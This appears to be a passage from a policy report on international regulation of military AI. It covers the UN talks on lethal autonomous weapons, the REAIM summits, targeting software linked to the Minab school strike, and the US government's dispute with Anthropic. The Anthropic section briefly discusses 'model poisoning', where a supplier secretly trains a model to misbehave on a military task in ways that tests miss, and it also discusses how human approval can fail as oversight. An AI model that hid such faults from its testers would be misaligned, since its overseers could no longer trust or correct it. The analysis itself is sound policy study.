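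One advantage of this narrow mandate is that delegates have had to discuss what a machine attacks, how well it recognises a target and whether anyone can stop it. As a result, their drafts contain far more alignment requirements than any export rule does.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, whether it concerns a meeting's agenda or a treaty's text. A new protocol binds only the states that join it, but a state that doesn't intend to join can still stop the others from adopting it. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions avoided this by writing separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither, which is the usual argument for staying with the CCW. Russia called the CCW the best possible platform in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High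 Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

### The working definition

The experts worked for more than two years on a draft by their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The version in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system through these elements:

| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "lethal" | Excludes little, because a system still counts if an army uses it only to injure people or destroy objects |
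| "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | There must be a weapon, so software alone never qualifies |
| "identify, select, and engage a target" | The system must be able to do all three |
| "without intervention by a human operator" | This applies to those three tasks, so a person may still launch the system |
| A person may set the "parameters of the target(s)" | Telling the system to look for tanks does not take it out of the definition |
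| "without prejudice to any future understanding" | States may later change the definition or exclude some types of system |

Shortly before the experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, in den Bosch put on record that they understood the definition to depend on what a system "is capable of", according to a United Nations transcript. The definition therefore covers a drone with a fully autonomous mode even if its crew normally approve every shot. It probably also covers an air defence system like Iron Dome if it can fire without approval. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A test of purpose would have let manufacturers avoid the definition by describing their products as human-controlled, much as the EU's AI Act lets a provider define what its system is for.

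In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which seems to mark the main exception to the definition. If officers have identified a particular formation of six tanks and send a missile to destroy them, the weapon appears to fall outside the definition. If they send it to attack any tank in a valley, it falls inside, because the system identifies the tanks and selects which to hit. The line is sensible because in the first case a person has considered the actual targets. It is less clear if the six tanks disappear under trees for ten minutes and the missile has to identify them again.

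#### China's narrower definition

China proposed a much narrower definition in a working paper for the talks in 2018. It listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
5. It learns by itself, and its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

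If a weapon must have all five characteristics, hardly any weapon qualifies, and a manufacturer can avoid the definition by adding an off switch. The laws of war already prohibit weapons with the fourth characteristic, so banning this class would barely restrict an army that follows those laws. In 2022 China used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and said that others were acceptable if people kept control and could suspend them at any time.

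China joined the consensus on the experts' report in September 2026 and welcomed it. The report's definition is broader than China's, but it is only a working definition, so China has not given up its own.

### Prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest

Most supporters of new rules want a "two-tier approach". A Swiss delegate summarised it as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session.

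In the December draft, the prohibited tier covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering by their nature, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. It also covers attacks on civilians and any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The regulated tier covers all other autonomous weapons, which an army may use if it meets certain conditions.

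Nearly everything in the first tier is already illegal. The rule on unpredictable effects is the most useful part, because it applies the old prohibition on indiscriminate attacks to a typical weakness of AI. An army that does not know how its software will behave in a town would not be allowed to use the weapon there.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the first tier to go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which responds to the July draft, proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC can hardly imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously risk breaking the law, because it would have to recognise civilians, wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.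 The ban would deprive some armies of a useful weapon, especially an army with few soldiers that wants autonomous guns to hold a long front. That probably explains why the proposal has made so little progress.

The ICRC would also limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can become lawful targets through their location, purpose or use. A weapon programmed in the morning to attack a civilian bus carrying soldiers may not detect that the same bus is taking children home in the afternoon.

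On 3 September, during the final week, In den Bosch removed one of the text's stronger provisions. Under it, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already existed. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but continued to support the text.

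### Requirements for how the weapon behaves

The conditions in the regulated tier are among the closest things to alignment requirements in any international draft on AI. They developed as follows:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Changes and disputes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | "Context-appropriate" judgement and control under a responsible chain of command | Dispute over whether "human" applies to both words |
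| Predictability | Users must be able to anticipate and control the effects | The July draft also required targeting functions to be predictable and reliable, and mentioned traceability and explainability |
| Testing | Tests and evaluation, including realistic simulations | The July draft called for tests in realistic and variable surroundings |
| Targets, time and area | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks; only "military objects" | The July draft no longer restricted use to objects that are military by nature |
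| Changes during a mission | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | Türkiye accepted this on the understanding that weapons may still act within limits a person has authorised |
| Stopping | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or self-deactivation | Human Rights Watch urged delegates to keep the ability to deactivate |

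Limits on area do much more than they might seem to. Suppose a drone's software classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly, whether they are tanks or civilian cars. Over a plain with 10 tanks and 20 cars, it would on average mistake 0.2 cars for tanks:

20 × 0.01 = 0.2

Over a city with 10 tanks and 1,000 cars, the same software would mistake 10 cars for tanks, about as many as the tanks it correctly identified:

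1,000 × 0.01 = 10

A test result of 99 per cent is therefore little help in judging whether an attack would be lawful. Commanders also need to know where the weapon will fly and for how long, so the drafts combine testing with limits on the weapon's use.

The requirement to be able to stop an attack is weaker than it first appears, because the December draft lets states choose between timely deactivation and a built-in mechanism such as self-destruction. A missile that loses contact with its operators could meet the requirement by destroying itself after 30 minutes, but nobody could call it back if a school bus arrived after 10. Armies want this choice because enemies jam radio links.

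The phrase "human judgement and control" caused the most difficulty. During the last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended that "human" apply to both judgement and control. But on the final day, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", which leaves open whether the control has to be human. Türkiye added that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

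The terms for predictability were also controversial. In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not recognise some of them as agreed terms in the laws of war. He kept the provision and added an explanation of what it required. After the report was adopted, he told the preparatory meeting that it still called for control and human judgement, and for measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the report did not reflect all the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

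Most of these conditions use the word "should", and the report creates no legal duties. A future treaty that made them binding would still need to specify how much predictability it requires, and none of the drafts sets an error rate.

### US Directive 3000.09

The US armed forces already have rules that resemble many of these conditions. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is close to the UN definition. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and for some weapons that judgement may come before launch. It does not require a person to approve each attack, although many people believe it does.

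The directive contains both oversight duties and alignment requirements. Senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before the armed forces receive it. Developers must show through realistic tests that it works as expected, even against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from an operator. The weapon needs testing again after a significant change, including one that results from machine learning.

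Some weapons do not need the senior review, such as supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive's instruction to break off an attack or ask for input is more precise than anything in the December draft, so the United States cannot easily argue that requirements like those in the UN drafts are impractical. But the directive prohibits no class of autonomous weapon, and it is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress or any other country. The US objection to a treaty makes more sense as a wish to keep control over when such requirements apply and when to change them.

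### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met from 16 to 21 November 2026. Most wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen supported a one-year deadline, according to Løvold, who favours a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts of the proposal.

Supporters of a treaty then made several concessions. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a proposal to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", wording that no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions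 and restrictions" had been removed.

The final document gives the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus, according to the legal news service JURIST. They are then to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That choice will also require consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a treaty after the drafting ends. Because the mandate no longer mentions "prohibitions and restrictions", it does not guarantee that the instrument will prohibit anything.

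The main participants wanted quite different results:

- **The United States** preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.
- **Russia** maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. In September it had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further limits, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.
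- **China** supported further development of rules within the convention and a mandate that every party could accept. This commits it to less than a call for a binding treaty would.
- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** led the push for a binding protocol.
- **The Red Cross** called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", the aim of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement released during the conference. It regretted the outcome.

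Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count made halfway through the conference. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The 98 may also include states that are not among the convention's 128 parties. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, but only 66 of them were parties.

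Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The description has some merit, because the previous mandate was only for "elements of an instrument" and the new one is for the instrument itself. But after more than a decade of talks, supporters had hoped for a decision in 2026, and they now have to wait until at least 2028. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere. They could probably agree on a stronger text that way, but the states building many of the weapons would not be part of it.

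### Does existing law suffice?

Russia is right that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Every draft of the experts' text includes this principle, and a commander who sends a weapon to attack civilians commits the same crime whether or not the weapon chooses its own targets. General rules also stay relevant longer than technical ones, such as Germany's 2018 use of self-awareness as a test for whether a weapon is autonomous.

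These rules are hard to apply when a machine makes the final choice. Suppose a commander sends 20 armed drones to spend six hours looking for armoured vehicles over an area 30 kilometres across. The law requires the commander to take all feasible precautions and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, but it does not settle whether the "attack" is the launch or each separate strike. If it is the launch, the commander has to estimate the harm for all six hours in advance, including harm to people who have not yet arrived. If each strike is an attack, nobody weighs the harm against the advantage when it happens. Two conscientious military lawyers could disagree about whether six hours is too long, because existing law sets no specific time limit.

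Existing law also does not bind every state equally. Türkiye, which like the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, formally stated that it would conduct weapons reviews only according to its own obligations.

The claim that existing law suffices is correct about which weapons the law covers, but it is a weak argument against more specific rules. The record of Article 36 reviews suggests that a treaty would not solve the problem of compliance. A ban on targeting people would also be hard to verify, because a software update could make an anti-tank weapon target soldiers. More specific rules would probably be most useful to armies that want to obey the law, because their engineers would know what to build and test for.

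### What the definition leaves out

Suppose an army uses a program that analyzes drone video and recommends 100 buildings a day for attack. An officer approves each one and an artillery crew fires. The program is not an autonomous weapon under the working definition, because it identifies and ranks targets but cannot engage them, and a person intervenes before every attack. This remains true even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on each building.

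None of the conditions on testing, predictability or bias would then apply to the program, although its mistakes could kill as many people as a drone's. The December draft calls on states to reduce automation bias. That danger is greatest when a person has to approve a machine's suggestions, but requiring this approval usually keeps a system outside the definition.

A general language model is even further from the definition. A model that an army uses to summarise intelligence or draft an order to attack remains ordinary software. If engineers connect the same model to a drone's camera and weapon so that it can find and attack targets by itself, the combination becomes an autonomous weapon system, even if the model's weights have not changed. The state that fields the drone would have to test the combination, but the company that trained the model would have no duties under the text. Under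 the December draft, states should also review changes that significantly affect how a weapon chooses targets. A routine update from the company might make such a change, and the army would have to realise that it needed a new review.

An army could also combine these exceptions. For example, a program could recommend attacking a formation of six tanks, an officer could approve the attack within seconds, and a missile could then destroy that "specific group of targets". Machines would have found, proposed and hit the targets, but perhaps neither the program nor the missile would count as an autonomous weapon. One argument against this reading is that, under In den Bosch's explanation, the personnel must have "themselves determined" the group. A state that wanted to close the gap could ask the experts to write those words into the instrument and to specify how much an officer must check before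 the personnel count as having determined the group themselves.

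## Military AI that is not a weapon: the REAIM summits and the UN General Assembly

Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve usually falls outside the UN's working definition of an autonomous weapon, as do most other military uses of AI. Since 2023 governments have increasingly discussed a wider category, "AI in the military domain", which includes this software, intelligence analysis, logistics, training and cyber defence. The texts they have agreed on are not binding.

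### A wider category

For about a decade, diplomats discussed military AI mainly as a question of autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, describes how the discussion broadened after 2023. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), covers the technology from early design to sale, use and decommissioning. It includes "systems that support military operations" but excludes civilian AI.

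The new category of military AI depends on who uses a system, whereas the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do. A translation model becomes military AI when an army adopts it, even if its weights stay the same.

Many governments have not yet worked out a position on this wider subject. When the UN Secretary-General asked for views on it, 31 states replied, compared with 73 when he asked about autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues report that many states wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

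### The Hague summit and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023 and has led the process with South Korea. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and researchers to develop and use military AI responsibly. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, more than 50 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China. The text was general enough that signing it committed neither to much.

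The United States presented its own text at the same summit and revised it that November. The State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) applies to all military AI. States that endorse it say they will, among other things:

- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, whether or not these involve weapons
- train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias
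- give each system well-defined uses and test it for them throughout its life
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The last two commitments resemble alignment requirements. They are similar to the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons but also cover software that does not fire weapons. However, the declaration has no legal force, and each state judges its own compliance. More than 50 states have joined, but China and Russia have not.

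### Seoul and A Coruña

The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that more than 60 countries endorsed, including the United States but not China. The Blueprint called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that the United States had put in the first version of its own declaration and then dropped.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), offers much more practical advice. It states that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right amount of human involvement depends partly on the operators' training and fatigue. It also advises armies to link each system to the uses they have tested it for, keep audit trails and report incidents.

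The document often uses weak verbs. It invites states to "consider" risk assessments before deployment and to "recognise the need to consider" the risks of unexpected behaviour, so a government could endorse the second provision without ever testing for such behaviour.

Fewer states signed in A Coruña than in Seoul. Of the 85 that attended, 35 endorsed the text at the summit and 40 had done so by late February. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan but not the United States, China, Russia or India. Delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, according to Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

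An independent commission set up by the first summit made five core recommendations, but RSIS finds only two of them in the document. The missing ones are a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS also doubts whether there will be a fourth summit.

### The General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. The resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. Otherwise it mostly "encourages" states to assess the implications and talk to each other. The United States was one of 22 sponsors of the October draft.

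A year later the United States voted against the follow-up resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. The resolution's main practical decision was to hold a three-day meeting, so the United States is unlikely to have opposed it for fear of the duties it would create. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration helps to explain a similar American reversal on autonomous weapons.

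On the same day, the Assembly "demanded" human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against.

The three-day meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not attend, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Participants discussed ideas ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure. The participants agreed only that more talks would be useful and left the next step to the General Assembly session that began in September.

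| Text | Main content | Major powers |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | General appeal for responsible use | United States and China joined |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Oversight, training, testing for defined uses, ability to switch systems off | United States led it; China and Russia stayed out |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Principles on law, human control and accountability | United States joined; China declined |
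| General Assembly resolution, 2024 | International law applies; request for a report | United States sponsored it; Russia voted against |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Three-day meeting | United States and Russia voted against |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Advice on testing, audit trails and decision support | United States and China declined |

### How software proposes a target

Targeting software shows why the wider category matters. Armies differ in the details, but a decision-support system for targeting might work like this:

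1. Satellites, drones and intercepted phone calls supply data.
2. Models label the data. The vehicle-finding model, for example, marks army trucks in an aerial image.
3. The software links these labels to older records, such as a database entry that lists the building beside the trucks as a barracks.
4. It compares the result with criteria that staff have set, then proposes the building as a target and ranks it against others.
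5. An analyst checks the proposal against fresh images and lists of protected places such as schools, and estimates the harm to civilians.
6. An officer approves or rejects the attack.

People choose the data and criteria in advance, but they judge the particular target only in the last two steps. By then the proposal may look settled, even if the model's identification of the trucks was uncertain or the database entry was ten years old.

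Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are mistakes. Analysts who spend half an hour on each target might catch eight of the mistakes, so the army would attack two wrong targets. If they had 30 seconds for each, they might catch only one, and the army would attack nine. A person would have approved every attack in both cases, so both would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval.

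More time does not help analysts who rely on the same outdated record as the software. They need a separate source, such as a recent photograph or someone who knows the neighbourhood.

Supporters argue that these systems can be more accurate than people and help protect civilians. That is plausible, particularly if software does the routine work and leaves analysts more time for doubtful cases. But an army can also use the time saved to attack more targets.

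### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir, is the best-known system of this kind. Klare reports that US forces used it to help identify targets in Iran during the war that began on 28 February 2026. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds:

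86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds

This figure does not show how long anyone spent checking a target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets before the war.

On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, reportedly killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had not published the results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* appeared in July. That article also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that American lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July. Newsweek wrote in late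 November that the Pentagon still had not released them.

The most detailed account of the causes is a September Bloomberg report, in which officials involved in the unpublished review reportedly blamed faulty intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats these findings, but its headline overstates them, since AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon has made no such public statement. The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* identifies the AI system as Maven, but it relies on the same Bloomberg report, so it is not independent confirmation.

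Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, and the company's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

The company's denial and the officials' account could both be largely true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, software that worked as designed might have proposed it as a target. A test of the model alone could easily miss a fault in the data and in how people checked it. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, or whether Maven proposed the school at all.

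The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The more specific American rules added little, because neither the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons nor its legal reviews have to cover software that only proposes targets. The US Political Declaration does cover such software and calls for training against automation bias, but nobody outside the US government can enforce it.

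### Commercial models in military intelligence

Armies increasingly build these systems from civilian products. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes how Ukraine used computer vision to search drone footage for Russian troops, and points out that civilian developers rarely design their products with military uses in mind.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that governments have been looking for the wrong dangers in such models. Policy on dual-use AI concentrates on whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, while commercial models are spreading the ability to watch people and find targets. Developers train these models on personal data from the web and data brokers, data that can also be useful to an intelligence service. Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to remove personal data from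 training sets, and they suggest that armies may need to keep their AI separate from commercial models altogether.

They are right that the existing categories miss this use. A compute threshold, for instance, does not distinguish a model that summarises medical records from one that summarises intercepted calls, and a small model can do either job.

The proposed remedy is less convincing, because a model trained without personal data could still help to find a particular person if the targeting system gets that data from intelligence files while it is running. Lavender and Gospel, the examples from Gaza, support the argument only indirectly because, as Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, neither is a foundation model. In 2024 their evidence about foundation models was mostly proposals and sales pitches. The reports about Claude and Maven have since made the concern more concrete.

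The UN handles civilian and military AI separately, which makes commercial models harder to discuss. Its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance deal only with non-military uses, while the resolutions on military AI exclude the civilian domain. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and armies therefore has to be discussed in two separate processes. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026), written by staff of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, reports that the June meeting paid little attention to companies and that most large technology firms in the field took no active part. Delegates also treated data as a neutral input, although armies may get it through mass surveillance that human rights law restricts.

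Joris and colleagues want military rules to build on existing civilian ones, such as the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. These would be useful models for duties on companies. But governments deliberately excluded defence from both, so they would have to agree to something they have already refused.

### Broad scope and weak duties

The wider category has an advantage over the one used in the weapons talks because it includes the databases, staffing and training that may have mattered most in Minab. It also applies long before an attack, when an army decides what to buy and how many analysts to keep.

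The breadth of military AI makes firm rules harder to write. Software that schedules truck repairs has little in common with software that selects buildings to bomb, and a text that covers both tends to contain only general terms such as "appropriate" care. The drafts on autonomous weapons contain much more specific conditions, such as limits on the area and duration of an attack. But a narrow subject does not guarantee binding rules. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports no firm commitment from the November conference.

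A category between the two would probably work better. The Secretary-General's report lists "AI systems that directly support combat operations" among 11 priorities for future talks, as Bruun and colleagues note. Such a category would include Maven and leave out the repair schedule. States could then apply the conditions from the weapons drafts to software that proposes targets, and add rules on how old its data can be and how long analysts have to check it.

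Governments can act without a treaty. An army could order its officers to reject any building the software proposes as a target unless they have a recent image of it from a source the software did not use. Officers could also be required to record when the image was taken and how long the check lasted, so that investigators could establish after a strike whether anyone had really checked the target.

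## Anthropic and the US Department of War: one model under conflicting labels

In February 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, threatened the AI company Anthropic with two opposite labels. It could declare Anthropic a danger to its supply chain, or it could treat the company's model Claude as essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it. The department chose to declare Anthropic a danger and issued two *supply chain risk designations* under different laws. Such a designation is a US procurement finding that a supplier's product threatens national security systems. One court has since set aside the first designation, and another has upheld the second.

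### The agreement and the January memorandum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, at first without dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on uncontested facts. In March 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into its work.

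Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department had not identified either limit as a supply chain risk before March 2026.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid a lawful use that it considers unsafe.

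Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be grave. He supported the restriction on surveillance because existing law was not, in his view, written for what AI makes possible, and because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

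The first reason is technical, and better models could remove it. The Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons for a similar reason. The objection to surveillance is also partly technical, but it is partly an objection to the law, and testing Claude could not resolve that part.

### The February meeting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He did not describe the models as unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Biden's reporting rules for AI developers were based on the same act.

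The two threats are slightly less contradictory than they sound, because a department can badly need a product and still worry about depending on its maker. But the second threat fits poorly with a fear of sabotage, since no sensible department would force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software for military operations.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The war with Iran began a day later, and the military reportedly used Claude in it through Maven.

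Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic controlled after delivery

Three things limit what people can do with Claude, and they work quite differently:

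| Layer | What it does | In the department's version | Anthropic's control after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusts the model so that it follows human values and intentions more reliably | Built into each version | None over a delivered model, but Anthropic trains its successor |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores but cannot intervene | None, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
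| Usage policy | Makes customers promise to avoid certain uses | Prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | A contractual right only, with no view of what users ask |

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but the evidence contradicted this. A delivered model is a fixed set of weights, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or switch it off. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before the department installs it.

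The government gradually abandoned the claim. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders might well shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk of updates. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

The government's remaining fear was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train the next version of its model to fail or misbehave on a military task. This is technically possible because nobody can read a model's weights and see everything it has learned, and a test will miss a fault that appears only in a situation the testers did not think of. But it is equally possible with any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" AI.

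Its reason for singling out Anthropic was therefore a lack of trust. Besides the contract dispute, Michael cited an Anthropic executive's remark to a contractor that questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic did not act to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

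Michael also said that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. This is the department's best practical example, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a company's answer. But the restriction was contractual, and Anthropic had no means of stopping an officer who went ahead without calling.

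### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth used two statutes, and the outcome depended heavily on a few words in each:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Includes sabotage and malicious functions, but also "manipulate" |
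| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It filed both cases on 9 March.

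### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin, who had provisionally blocked the government's measures in March, held in her final ruling that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. The law's list of dangerous acts does not include "manipulate". The list ends with "subvert", and Lin read it as covering covert acts and hacks, not a position that a supplier takes openly in contract talks. The law's history supports her reading. Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

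Lin also found the designation arbitrary. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. He stated that none would be enough, but the government's records don't discuss any alternatives. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

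Lin accepted that the department may stop buying Claude whenever it likes. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which makes the designation look unnecessary as well as harsh. The government replied that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of products it bought from other contractors. This was a real problem, because contractors had built Claude into their software. But Michael did not mention it in his memorandum, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms.

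### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

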